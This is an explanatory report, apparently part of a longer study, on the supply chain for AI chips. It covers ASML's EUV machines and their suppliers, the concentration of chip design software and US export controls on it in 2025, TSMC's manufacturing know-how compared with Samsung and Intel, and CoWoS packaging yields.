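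That is slightly finer than a single EUV exposure can print, so DUV machines can in principle print the lines of a very advanced chip. But the film method produces only regular parallel lines, and the factory needs more exposures to cut them into useful shapes. Each exposure requires its own coating, baking, developing, etching, cleaning and measuring. If the second exposure lands slightly off position, one gap becomes too wide and its neighbour too narrow.

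Losses from defects also compound with each pass, as they do with each layer of an HBM stack. If each pass leaves 99% of chips without a fatal defect, a chip design with ten very fine layers has a yield of 90% with one pass per layer and 74% with three.

Multi-patterning takes up machine time as well. ASML's main immersion machines will process 330 wafers an hour from 2027, according to the *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). A layer that needs three passes would cut that to 110 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for one pass through a current EUV machine. An EUV machine costs more than twice as much as an immersion machine, so higher throughput alone does not justify its price. Much of the saving comes from needing fewer etching and deposition steps.

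In July 2026, ASML told investors that memory makers were increasingly replacing multi-patterning with single EUV exposures because it was more cost-effective (*Transcript investor call Q2 2026*, 2026). HBM, like logic dies, therefore depends on EUV machines. Memory accounted for 49% of ASML's system sales in the second quarter, and ASML expected its memory revenue to grow by 75% over the year.

### Inside the machine

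No ordinary lamp or laser gives off enough EUV light, so ASML makes it from tin. A generator shoots tiny molten droplets through a vacuum chamber at 70 metres a second, and a weak laser pulse flattens each one, according to ASML. A much stronger pulse then turns the flattened droplet into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons. The plasma reaches about 220,000 °C, according to World of Photonics, and emits light at 13.5 nanometres. The laser hits 50,000 droplets a second, so at that speed they are only 1.4 millimetres apart. Only a few per cent of the laser's energy becomes usable light.

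A curved mirror called the collector gathers the light and sends it into the rest of the machine. The mirror faces the exploding tin, which would soon coat it with metal if nothing removed it. A flow of gas, mainly hydrogen, turns stray tin into gaseous compounds and carries them away, so a collector typically lasts well over a year, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*.

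Nearly every material absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the beam has to travel through a near-vacuum and be focused with mirrors instead of lenses. A single surface reflects almost none of the light, so Zeiss, the German optics company that makes the mirrors, coats them with more than 100 alternating layers, mostly of molybdenum and silicon. Each pair of layers is about half a wavelength thick, or just under 7 nanometres, so the faint reflections from all the pairs reinforce one another. The largest mirrors are a metre across and smooth to within tens of picometres, less than the thickness of an atom.

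Even such a mirror absorbs about 30% of the light. The standard machine has four mirrors in the illuminator, which shapes the beam, and six in the projection optics, and the mask is a mirror too. After eleven reflections, only about 2% of the light (0.7¹¹) is left, which is why the source has to be so powerful. Zeiss removed one illuminator mirror from the High NA design, which by the same arithmetic lets through 43% more light.

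The mask and the wafer each sit on a moving stage. The beam lights only a narrow strip of the mask at a time, so the stages sweep in opposite directions to expose a whole field. The mask moves four times as fast as the wafer because its pattern is four times as large. At 230 wafers an hour, the machine has less than 16 seconds for the dozens of fields on each wafer. A second wafer stage saves time by letting the machine measure one wafer while it exposes another.

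Measurement matters because a chip has dozens of layers, and each has to line up with the one below to within a nanometre or two. Chipmakers print the most intricate layers with EUV and the others with various DUV machines, so the layers have to line up even when they are printed by machines with quite different optics. Sensors read alignment marks on the wafer, and the machine corrects for any stretching or tilting before it exposes the wafer. The light also heats the optics, and a change of a few thousandths of a degree can distort the image enough to spoil a chip. Thousands of small actuators adjust the optical elements to compensate. Separate instruments then check the alignment of the printed layers. The latest version of ASML's own instrument, YieldStar, is 60% faster than the previous one.

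| Part | Maker | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Light source, including the droplet generator | Cymer (part of ASML since 2013) | San Diego, California |
| Laser that hits the tin | Trumpf | Ditzingen, Germany |
| Collector, illuminator and projection mirrors | Zeiss | Oberkochen and Wetzlar, Germany |
| Mask stage | ASML | Wilton, Connecticut |
| Wafer stages and final assembly | ASML | Veldhoven, Netherlands |

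High NA machines expose only half as much area at a time as standard EUV machines, which is a drawback for AI chips. Their optics shrink the pattern twice as much in one direction so that the mask can stay the same size. Each of Rubin's dies fills the full area of a standard machine, so it would not fit. Chipmakers can print such a die in two halves and stitch them together, or use larger masks. TSMC is leading a consortium with ASML to replace today's 6-inch masks with 12-inch ones in the first half of the 2030s. TSMC plans to introduce High NA around 2030, and Samsung plans to do so in 2028. Intel already prints some layers of a laptop processor with High NA in Oregon, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026).

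### From California to Veldhoven

Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT projected the first images made with EUV light in the mid-1980s. US researchers at Bell Labs and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory followed within a few years. Livermore and its neighbours Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley had unusual experience with X-ray optics and plasmas, much of it from weapons and fusion research.

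After federal funding for the project ended in 1996, Intel formed a consortium called EUV LLC with AMD and Motorola in 1997. The members agreed to pay the three laboratories about $250 million to continue the work, in return for rights to the results. By 2001 the laboratories had built a prototype that printed full-size fields.

The Department of Energy's laboratories don't make production machines, and the United States had few companies left that could. The largest, Silicon Valley Group, was much smaller than its foreign rivals. Nikon and Canon were the obvious candidates, but US officials and members of Congress did not want to give publicly funded research to Japanese firms after a decade of trade disputes over chips. ASML came from the Netherlands, a smaller ally that did not threaten the US chip industry. The department let ASML take part in 1999 after the company promised to do research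 in the United States and buy parts there. In 2001, ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the last large US lithography maker, including its site in Connecticut.

The exclusion of Nikon and Canon gave ASML a head start, but it does not fully explain why they dropped out. Europe had its own programme, which reached an important milestone at a 1995 workshop in Oberkochen, according to Zeiss's *Extremely precise, extremely successful* (2025). Japan had one too, and Nikon built a full-field EUV machine in the late 2000s without access to the American work.

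The harder problem was the light source, which remained far too weak for factory use for more than a decade. Any company that kept developing EUV had to fund years of work without sales. Nikon and Canon were poorly placed to do so, because ASML had taken most of the immersion market from Nikon, and Canon had never established itself there. Nikon gave up EUV to concentrate on DUV, and Canon turned to nanoimprint, which stamps the pattern into the resist.

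ASML had more income and found others to share the cost. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC together bought 23% of the company and promised €1.38 billion for its research. The next year ASML bought Cymer to speed up work on the light source. Smartphones with chips made by EUV did not go on sale until 2019. The decisions in Washington help explain why the winner was not Japanese, but the cost of funding development for so long better explains why only one company makes the machines.

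### What keeps rivals out

A new entrant would first need mirrors. Zeiss supplies its lithography optics to ASML under an exclusive arrangement, as Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026) explains, and they are made only in Oberkochen and Wetzlar. Zeiss says the latest optics draw on more than 2,000 patents and 25 years of research, with around 1,200 partners and funding from the German government and the European Union. Its equipment is also hard to copy. Zeiss checks High NA mirrors in a vacuum chamber five metres wide, using a measuring device that weighs about 150 tonnes.

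ASML and Zeiss are tied to each other financially. ASML owns a quarter of Zeiss's semiconductor business, and by the end of 2025 it had lent the business €1.91 billion and paid it €1.19 billion in advance for optics. ASML warns in its annual report that if Zeiss could not produce for a prolonged period, ASML "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". The Zeiss unit would be in much the same position without ASML, whose purchases in 2025 came to €4.41 billion, equal to 87% of the unit's revenue in its financial year to September 2025.

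EUV machines also sell in small numbers. About half a dozen companies buy them, and ASML ships about 65 of the standard type a year. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and a rival would have to spend heavily for years before its first sale. Buyers would probably welcome a rival. ASML completed talks with its main customers on higher prices in 2026, which will start to affect its results in 2027, and the planned increases have reportedly upset TSMC. China has the strongest reason to pay for an alternative, since the Dutch government does not let ASML sell it EUV machines. A few US start-ups are working on other light sources, but nobody sells a competing machine yet.

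### Can ASML make enough of them?

In July 2026, ASML (2026) reported that it could make about 65 standard ("low NA") EUV machines and 130 immersion DUV machines that year. It planned to raise both figures by 30% in 2027 and was looking into a further 30% increase for 2028.

| Year | Standard EUV | Immersion DUV | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about 65 | about 130 | expected shipments |
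| 2027 | about 85 | about 170 | planned |
| 2028 | about 110 | about 220 | under study |

At that point Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told investors that ASML had the capacity to meet demand, although demand was still changing, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). But three months later, in October, ASML announced that its planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that it was looking for ways to go beyond the second 30% increase, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers had asked about placing orders for 2029 and 2030.

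Orders support the claim of scarcity, though a seller that is raising its prices has some reason to emphasize it. ASML had nearly sold out its 2027 EUV production by July, before the October warning. Customers also told ASML they expected their own chip supply to fall short until at least 2028.

Counting machines understates the increase in supply because new models are faster. ASML estimates that the EUV machines it ships in 2027 will add about 45% more wafer capacity than those it ships in 2026. A new model, due to ship in small numbers in 2027, will process 260 wafers an hour, up from 230. Chipmakers can also upgrade the machines they already own, often with little more than new software, and get the extra capacity immediately. Upgrades and service brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 28% of ASML's sales. Chipmakers therefore still depend on ASML after buying a machine.

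For the next two years, ASML plans to expand within its existing buildings, mainly by assembling machines faster. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML is cutting the time to build one from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16. If the number of assembly bays stays the same, that raises output by 38% to 47%. This is enough for the 30% increase planned for 2027, but not for a second 30% increase, which would bring the total to 69%. ASML is therefore also moving prototypes and research machines out of the bays. Its new campus will not add capacity until after 2028.

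Faster assembly raises output only if ASML gets enough parts, and ASML acknowledges in its 2025 annual report that Zeiss's capacity limits the number of systems it can produce. Each EUV mirror takes months to make, and Zeiss's High NA equipment cannot make standard mirrors. Zeiss is adding about 25,000 square metres in Oberkochen for production and related work, but it only moved into the first new building, which contains offices, four years after breaking ground (Zeiss, 2026). The rest will open in stages.

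A Zeiss executive said in the summer of 2026 that the company could meet rising demand and expand further if necessary. Van Gerven (2026), in *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns*, points out that Zeiss has held up EUV production twice before, first when chipmakers adopted the technology and again during the pandemic. Zeiss has to commit to a level of production long before anyone knows how many machines customers will want. In 2025, for example, ASML expected weaker sales of DUV immersion machines the following year and had Zeiss prepare for fewer. Demand then rose, and immersion shipments were low in the first half of 2026 before ASML could catch up.

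Zeiss is the supplier best documented as limiting ASML's output, though others among ASML's 5,100 suppliers may also limit it. Heise's *Lithography systems* (2026) also names Trumpf, whose lasers have no substitute in the current machine.

### The other tools in the factory

Lithography prints a pattern in resist, but other machines turn it into a circuit. Deposition machines lay down thin films of metal, insulator or silicon, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time. Etching machines then remove whatever the resist leaves exposed, usually with plasma. A wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times. The leading makers of these machines are Applied Materials and Lam Research, both from California, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The same kinds of machine make the vertical connections in HBM. Multi-patterning replaces some lithography with etching and deposition, so a factory without EUV needs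 more of these tools.

The market for inspection machines, which look for defects and measure the results of each step, is more concentrated. KLA, another Californian company, has more than half of it. Without these machines, a factory can still process wafers but struggles to find out why they fail, which matters most when a new process has a low yield.

Japan's strongest position is in the machines that work alongside lithography. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the equipment that coats wafers with resist before an EUV exposure and develops them afterwards. Masks also need special machines, because a defect in a mask repeats in every field the factory prints with it. Manufacturers write the mask patterns with electron-beam machines from either NuFlare of Japan or IMS Nanofabrication, an Austrian company that Intel controls. Lasertec of Yokohama is the only company that sells machines for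 inspecting finished masks with EUV light. KLA's inspection machines, which use longer wavelengths or electrons, can do some of the same work but miss certain defects that only show up under EUV.

The United States and its allies therefore depend on each other. No advanced factory runs without American deposition, etching and inspection tools, and no EUV machine works without the light source made in San Diego. This gives Washington considerable power to deny equipment to others, though less in etching and deposition, where Tokyo Electron can often supply the tools instead unless Japan applies similar rules. Washington has much less ability to secure machines for itself. No US company could make the mirrors if production in Oberkochen stopped. And if the United States withheld Cymer's light sources, it would also cut off new EUV machines for Intel, Micron and TSMC's factories in Arizona.

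## Who controls the software used to design chips?

The United States has more control over design software than over any other input. Two of the three main suppliers, Synopsys and Cadence, are American. The third, Siemens EDA, is German-owned but grew out of the American company Mentor Graphics, and a US order in 2025 interrupted all three firms' business in China. But none of their software can prepare a chip design for TSMC's factories without confidential data from TSMC.

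### From code to layout

Engineers begin a chip design by writing code, usually in a language called SystemVerilog, that specifies how data should move between the chip's storage elements on each tick of its clock. They can write it in any text editor, but in most large chips only 20–30% of the code is new, according to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026). The rest comes from earlier designs or from licensed circuit blocks, which do standard jobs such as connecting the chip to its memory. A team without licensed blocks would have to design its own and prove that they meet each industry standard.

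Simulators then run the code on test inputs and compare the results with a reference model. Engineers define which inputs are allowed, and the software generates millions of random combinations of them. For critical parts, other programs prove mathematically that a circuit behaves correctly for every input. Emulators, which are large arrays of reprogrammable chips, run the design about 1,000 times faster than a simulator, so programmers can start an operating system on it months before the chip exists. Without these tools, engineers would find most of their mistakes in finished silicon. Checking the design takes up to 70% of the total effort.

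Synthesis converts the code into a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The software picks the gates from a library of cells that suit the foundry's process, and trades off speed, power and area. Engineers could do this by hand for thousands of transistors, but not for billions. A separate program proves that the gates do the same thing as the code.

Placement and routing turns a design from a list of parts into a physical layout by giving each cell a position on the die and connecting the cells through as many as 19 layers of metal. This takes two to three months and dozens of attempts.

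The software then checks the chip's timing. At 5 gigahertz, a clock tick lasts 0.2 nanoseconds, and every signal has to reach its destination within that time. The software calculates the delay along each path under different combinations of transistor speed, voltage and temperature. A 3-nanometre design needs 20 to 30 or more of these combinations, compared with five to seven at 28 nanometres. Without this step, a chip might work on a cool test bench but give wrong answers in a hot server.

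The last programs check that the layout matches the intended circuit and follows the foundry's rules, such as those on the width and spacing of wires. A 3-nanometre process has more than 25,000 rules. A layout that breaks them may contain short circuits or shapes that the factory cannot print, and the foundry will not accept it. Once the layout passes, the designer sends it to the foundry, a step called tape-out.

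### Why three firms dominate

*EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) estimates that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA earned about $16 billion of the $18 billion that customers spent on design software, emulators and licensed circuit blocks in 2025. Synopsys earned about $8 billion, including revenue from Ansys, a simulation company it bought that year. Cadence earned $5.3 billion and Siemens EDA between $2.2 billion and $2.5 billion.

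Individual design steps are more concentrated than design software as a whole, which scored only 2,030 on the concentration index. Because a simulator cannot replace a timing checker, each step can be treated as its own market, in line with Akimitsu's definition. The shares estimated by Kundojjala and colleagues then give much higher scores. The last column uses the lowest share in each range and leaves out smaller suppliers, so the true scores are higher still.

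| Step | Leading tools | Share | Index (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Synopsys VCS; Cadence Xcelium | 45–50%; 40–45% | 3,625 |
| Emulation | Cadence Palladium; Synopsys ZeBu | 55–60%; 35–40% | 4,250 |
| Synthesis | Synopsys Design Compiler | 84–85% | 7,056 |
| Timing checks | Synopsys PrimeTime | over 90% | 8,100 |
| Foundry rule checks | Siemens Calibre | over 85% | 7,225 |

In placement and routing, Synopsys and Cadence together handle nearly every advanced chip.

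Their position is partly due to the age of their code. Synopsys introduced the first commercial synthesis tool in 1987 and has improved it ever since. Mentor's history suggests how hard it is to start again. Mentor was the largest supplier in the late 1980s, with revenue of $380 million in 1989, when it decided to rewrite its entire range. The new version arrived years late, in 1992, and was slow and full of bugs. By then Cadence had overtaken Mentor. Siemens bought Mentor in 2017 for $4.5 billion.

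Foundries reinforce the position of established toolmakers by certifying tools for each process node and specifying which ones customers must use for the final checks. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all require a clean result from Calibre. A start-up with a better checker would have to persuade the foundries before it could sell to chip designers.

The largest customers also buy tools in bundles under multi-year agreements, so a rival has to compete with a product the customer has already paid for. Each design step uses the output of the previous one, so a team that changes its synthesis tool has to repeat placement, routing and all later checks. The suppliers also license many of the circuit blocks used in chips, and each block has to be adapted to the foundry's process. Synopsys lost early business on Intel's 18A process to Cadence because it did not have blocks ready for that process.

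But the cost of a failed chip may matter most. A set of masks for a leading-edge chip costs about $40 million, and Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that correcting and remaking a chip costs $50–100 million in total and takes 6 to 12 months. If a new supplier would save a customer $5 million on a project and a failed chip would cost $75 million, switching loses money on average when it raises the chance of failure by more than 6.7 percentage points (5 ÷ 75), before counting lost sales. Most customers who evaluate a competitor accept a discount from their existing supplier instead of switching, and at least 95% of customers for the core tools stay with their supplier each year.

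### The foundry's data

Synthesis software cannot choose gates, and a timing checker cannot calculate delays, without data about the factory that will make the chip. The foundry supplies these data in a process design kit (PDK), a set of files that design software can read. The kit contains the dimensions of the cells, their speed and power use under different conditions, electrical models of the transistors, the resistance of the wires, and the design rules. It leaves out the temperatures, chemicals and other details of the manufacturing recipe, so a customer can design for the process without learning how to copy it.

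Foundries develop the kit alongside the process. Version 0.1 is based entirely on simulations. Version 0.5 includes measurements from test chips, and ordinary customers usually start with it. Designers use version 1.0 for production. Intel gave early customers version 0.3 of its 18A kit in September 2022 and released version 1.0 in July 2024. Its first processors made with 18A came out in January 2026.

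Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens need early access to foundries' design kits because their tools and circuit blocks must be ready when designers start work. Foundries begin developing the kits with them about two years before production. In September 2025, TSMC expanded its work with all three to certify its latest design workflows, according to ABI Research's *Pressure on the Semiconductor Industry*. Foundries keep the kits secret and decide who gets them and when. The only production kit a foundry has fully opened to the public is for a 130-nanometre process more than 20 years old.

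US design software therefore depends on Taiwanese data for almost every frontier AI chip. If TSMC withheld the kit for a new node, Synopsys's programs would still run, but they could not produce a layout for that node. TSMC has little reason to do this, because it would lose customers. TSMC and other foundries also need the software firms. Foundries design new transistors in simulation before making them, and Synopsys owns Sentaurus, the leading program for this. The simulation results help form the earliest version of the kit.

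### What AI has changed

So far, AI has helped most with problems in which a computer can score many alternatives. Wong and colleagues report that AI increasingly speeds up the early choice of a chip's architecture, where engineers can compare candidates by performance, power and area. Chip designers built such tools for themselves before Synopsys offered one.

Most figures on the benefits of AI design tools come from the companies that sell them. Cadence reports that its AI tool Cerebrus had been used in more than 1,000 tape-outs by early 2025. That is good evidence that engineers use the tool, but it doesn't measure how much the tool improved their chips.

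There is less independent evidence, and it suggests that AI had not removed the main bottleneck by May 2026. Wong and colleagues describe a continuing shortage of engineers who check designs. They estimate that chip complexity grows by about 50% a year and design productivity by about 20%. On those figures, the work needed rises by 25% a year (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25) and doubles about every three years. These averages could miss recent gains from AI agents. Harvard Edge's *Phase 3 Begins* (2024), a university course text, explains that chip design is harder to automate than ordinary programming because programmers can test and correct code at once, while chip designers cannot undo a decision after manufacture and no set of tests covers everything.

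AI has also increased demand for the existing tools. An automated search may run them hundreds of times, and Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that AI features can multiply a project's use of the software by three to five. Coding agents might eventually make it much cheaper to write a rival synthesis program, but its developers would still need the foundry's kit and certification.

### The 2022 control on gate-all-around design

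The United States restricted some design software well before 2025. In December 2021, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, agreed to control software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors, the gate, which is the electrode that switches the current, completely surrounds the channel that carries the current. This reduces leakage and lets manufacturers make the transistor smaller.

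In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put export controls on some chip design software into effect through *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022). The rule covers software that is "specially designed" for gate-all-around chips and either turns design code into a chip layout or optimises power or timing. Exporters need a licence to send this software to China, whether or not it comes with a foundry's design kit.

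The same program can design many kinds of chip, which makes the control difficult to apply. The Bureau acknowledged this and asked the industry which features were particularly suited to gate-all-around circuits. The control also left out software for many advanced chips. Nvidia's Rubin, for example, uses TSMC's 3-nanometre generation, which still has an older type of transistor called a FinFET.

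### The restriction of May to July 2025

On 23 May 2025, the Bureau told Cadence and Siemens that they now needed a licence to supply a much wider range of design software and technology to China. It wrote to the companies individually instead of publishing a rule. According to Cadence's regulatory filing, quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence Design says engaging with BIS for clarification on EDA export license*, the requirement applied to exports, re-exports and transfers within a country whenever a party to the transaction was in China, and to Chinese military users anywhere. On that wording, the companies also needed a licence to supply the Chinese offices of foreign chip designers. The Bureau's stated reason was an "unacceptable risk" that the software would serve military purposes in China.

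Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and suspended its financial forecasts for the quarter and the year (Synopsys, 2025). It had earned nearly $1 billion in China in fiscal 2024, about 16% of its revenue, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact*. By 29 May, customers in mainland China could no longer download Cadence's software or Siemens's Calibre, though they could still access Synopsys's software, according to Caixin Global's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025). Synopsys then reportedly told its staff in China to stop sales and services. On 4 June, the head of Siemens's industrial software business confirmed in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025) that Siemens had also restricted access.

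The restriction ended as part of a trade deal. On 27 June, after talks in London and a call between Presidents Trump and Xi, China's commerce ministry described a framework for approving export applications and removing US restrictions (Caixin Global, *US Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China Amid Trade*, 2025). On 2 July, 40 days after the first letters, the Bureau withdrew the requirement for Synopsys and Cadence with immediate effect. Siemens announced the next day that it had restored full access and resumed sales and support.

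The restriction's effect on the companies is hard to measure. In the quarter from May to July, Synopsys's revenue from licensed circuit blocks fell by 8% from a year earlier to $428 million. According to Intrinsic Alpha's *Earnings Call Transcript*, chief executive Sassine Ghazi said the damage outlasted the restriction because customers hesitated to make multi-year commitments and wondered whether they could finish a chip they had started. But he also blamed a major foundry customer and Synopsys's own product decisions. Synopsys's revenue in China, excluding Ansys, fell by 22% over the full fiscal year.

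Cadence did much better than Synopsys under the same restriction, so the restriction alone cannot explain Synopsys's losses. Cadence's core software revenue grew by 16% in the quarter to the end of June, which included nearly all of the 40 days, and the company beat its forecasts (Cadence, 2025). Its sales in China also exceeded its guidance for the year. By the quarter to July 2026, Synopsys had returned to growth in licensed circuit blocks, though compared with a weak quarter the year before (Synopsys, 2026). Siemens does not report its design software business separately.

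### What a ban does to installed software

Customers usually run design software on their own computers, so it can keep working after a ban. Each time an engineer opens a program, the program checks a licence server, which holds a key issued by the supplier that expires on a set date. Suppliers once sold permanent licences, and customers could skip updates for years. Most licences now run for a fixed period, and customers who stop paying lose access to the software. A ban therefore cuts off new customers immediately and existing ones when their keys expire.

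The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) clarified US export controls on certain software keys that allow customers to use tools they already have. If a renewal key needs an export licence, a customer can count on using an installed copy only until the current key expires.

Even before that date, a copy loses some value without updates and support. Foundries revise their rules as a process matures, and a new node brings new cells and physical effects that an old version may not handle. An engineer who finds a bug shortly before tape-out can't ask the supplier for a fix. Old copies remain useful for older processes, where the rules have stopped changing. A leading-edge design takes 12 to 24 months. A customer with two years left on its licence could probably finish a chip already well advanced, but would take a large risk by starting a new one. This helps explain why a ban of less than six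 weeks worried Synopsys's customers.

Installed copies can also be transferred to other users. Cadence had sold design tools to an organisation linked to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university under US export restrictions. Cadence later agreed to transfer them to Phytium, a company also linked to the university, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. In July 2025, Cadence pleaded guilty to conspiracy and agreed to pay about $140 million in a combined criminal and civil settlement, according to Paul, Weiss' *US Software and Semiconductor Company Resolves Criminal and Civil Export Control Enforcement*. The prosecution for these transfers came more than four years after they took place.

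### How far US control goes

Siemens's German ownership made little difference in 2025, when the Bureau sent its notice to Siemens Industry Software Inc. in Plano, Texas, and the company complied. Germany could in principle pressure the parent company, and this would give Germany some leverage because the leading foundries require Siemens's Calibre software. No German government has tried this, and the United States could respond through the Texas business. The United States can therefore deny the leading design tools to a foreign customer almost by itself, which makes design software a partial exception to the claim that no one country controls the inputs to AI chips.

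Using that power has drawbacks. The Bureau justified its order by the risk of military use, but when the companies announced that the order had been withdrawn, they mentioned no change in that risk, and the timing suggests that the trade deal was the reason. Synopsys's management has also said that customers it cannot supply are turning to alternatives, typically Chinese ones.

The United States is also better placed to secure design software than memory or EUV machines, because the main developers are based there. The same isn't true of the data that make the software useful. Intel's design kit gives American designers a domestic option, but a design for TSMC's process won't work on Intel's without major changes. The designer has to replace the cell library and then repeat much of the work that follows.

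## Why are most AI chips made and packaged in Taiwan?

TSMC has spent nearly four decades, mostly in Taiwan, building up manufacturing knowledge that its design kits don't include. No rival yet matches it at the volume and yield that frontier AI chips need. It also packages most of these chips in Taiwan. Chipmaking and packaging both depend on materials that come largely from Japan.

### What a foundry knows

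Any company with enough money and the right export licences can buy chipmaking machines. The suppliers provide basic settings, but the foundry has to work out the full recipe, including the gas mixtures, temperatures and timings for a thousand or more steps. The steps affect one another. If a film comes out slightly too thick, an etch dozens of steps later may stop short. A wafer spends about three months in the factory, so engineers may have to wait that long to learn whether a change to an early step worked.

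A simple formula shows why AI chips need an especially mature process. If fatal defects fall at random, with D defects per square centimetre, the share of dies of area A that escape them is:

yield = e^(−A × D)

A standard lithography machine can expose a die of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 8.58 square centimetres. Each of Rubin's two dies is this size.

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² phone chip | Yield of an 8.58 cm² AI die |
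|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.6 | 55% | 0.6% |

Real AI dies have higher yields than this, because defects tend to cluster and designers include spare circuits so they can switch off faulty ones. But a process that is good enough for phone chips can still produce far too few working large AI dies.

Foundries reduce defects by tracing failures to their causes, and a foundry with more wafers and more varied designs has more failures to learn from. TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, according to its annual report, though most of those products don't use its newest processes. AI designers have benefited from this experience on N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre generation. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that the first version of N3 had yield problems when it began earning revenue in 2023. TSMC followed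 it with a cheaper version that needed far fewer EUV layers, and most of the early demand came from phone and PC chips. By the time the main AI chip families moved to N3, mostly in 2026, TSMC had years of experience making smaller dies on it.

Customers also have to trust a foundry with their designs and sales forecasts. They now start working with TSMC at least two to three years ahead, according to a transcript on SemiWiki of its January 2026 investor call. TSMC has never sold chips under its own name, so it has no product that could benefit from a customer's secrets or take priority in a shortage. Samsung sells phones and phone processors, and Intel's server processors compete with those of AMD and Nvidia. This conflict of interest gives customers a reason to prefer TSMC, although Nvidia also lists Samsung as one of its foundries.

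TSMC's pricing may also be part of the reason. Prices for its advanced wafers have risen by about 30% in two years, far less than memory prices. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors in July 2026 that customers could not survive a sudden four- or fivefold price increase.

### Samsung and Intel

On the same call, an analyst asked Wei about Samsung's large memory profits and Intel's government support. Wei replied that choosing a process and bringing it into production takes about five years (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but Intel's record supports him, since Intel needed more than three years to get from an early 18A design kit to its own first 18A processor.

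| | TSMC | Samsung | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest process in production | 2 nm (N2) | 2 nm | 18A |
| Yield on that process | not published | about 55%, reported August 2026 | not published |
| AI chip business | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Tesla; agreement with Broadcom | seeking Amazon and Microsoft |
| Share of revenue, first quarter of 2026 | 38% | 4% | 6% |

The revenue shares come from Counterpoint, as cited by 권 (2026) in *삼성전자, 美 테일러로 파운드리 승부수…인텔과 맞불*. They cover a broad market that includes packaging and companies that make their own chips, so they greatly understate TSMC's position in AI chips.

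Samsung began mass production at 2 nanometres in 2025, so it is level with TSMC by node name, but yield is its weak point. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* puts the yield near 55%, below what Samsung needs to make a profit on advanced processes. The formula implies that fewer than 1% of the largest AI dies would be free of defects if this figure refers to a die of 1 square centimetre, or about 8% if it refers to a die twice that size. A customer could split its processor into smaller dies, as AMD does, but this complicates packaging.

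Customers are still interested in Samsung. Tesla has signed a $16.5 billion contract for its AI6 chip, though volume production has reportedly slipped towards late 2027. Broadcom, which helps Google and others design AI chips, agreed in July 2026 to pursue up to $200 billion of memory and foundry business with Samsung by 2030. *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026) reported on 2 December that Amazon and Google were considering Samsung too. Samsung has little room for new orders right now because its production lines at 8 nanometres and below are full.

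Intel uses its 18A process for its own PC processor, Panther Lake, and its foundry business earns most of its revenue from Intel itself. In the second quarter of 2026, the foundry business lost $2.09 billion on revenue of $5.77 billion, or 36 cents per dollar of revenue. TSMC made an operating profit of 60 cents per dollar. Intel plans to start volume production of its next process, 14A, in 2028, but Chang (2026), in *Insight*, reports that an analyst expects this to slip beyond 2030.

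### How CoWoS works

TSMC's advanced packaging starts with the interposer, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes as a thin silicon wiring layer. The interposer connects the logic dies to the HBM. TSMC prints its fine wiring with lithography and adds vertical connections that carry power and signals through to the underside.

In the original version of CoWoS, the interposer is a single piece of silicon. For bigger packages, including Nvidia's Blackwell, TSMC instead sets small silicon bridges into a layer of moulded resin, because a single piece of silicon that large would break easily and need several exposures.

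TSMC then places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on the interposer, which is still part of a larger wafer at this point, hence the "chip on wafer" in the name. Thousands of solder bumps on each part have to line up with matching pads only tens of micrometres apart. TSMC melts the solder to make the joints, fills the gaps with resin and encloses the parts in a moulding compound. It then adds larger solder bumps underneath and cuts the wafer into separate units.

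In the "on substrate" step, the packager solders each unit to a small multilayer board called the package substrate, which spreads the connections far enough apart to connect to an ordinary circuit board. A metal lid or frame keeps the package flat and helps remove heat.

Some faults appear only after the parts are joined, so the finished package goes through another round of tests. For example, a joint may be open, or a link between memory and processor may fail at full speed or when hot.

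### The cost of a late fault

The resin makes it hard to remove one bad part and reuse the others, so one fault can waste the entire package. If TSMC attached each of Rubin's ten dies and stacks successfully 99% of the time, only about 90% of packages would work (0.99¹⁰). *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports a yield above 98%. If attaching the parts were the only source of failure, TSMC would have to attach each one successfully about 99.8% of the time to reach that yield.

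When packaging fails, the memory and logic inside the package are lost too, and Epoch AI's estimates for late 2025 put their cost at about five times that of the packaging. Packaging makes up 15% of component costs, so a rival that charged 20% less for it than TSMC would cut the total by 3%. The customer would still lose money by switching if the yield fell from 98% to below 95%. A new packager would therefore have to be nearly as reliable as TSMC from the start, even if it charged less.

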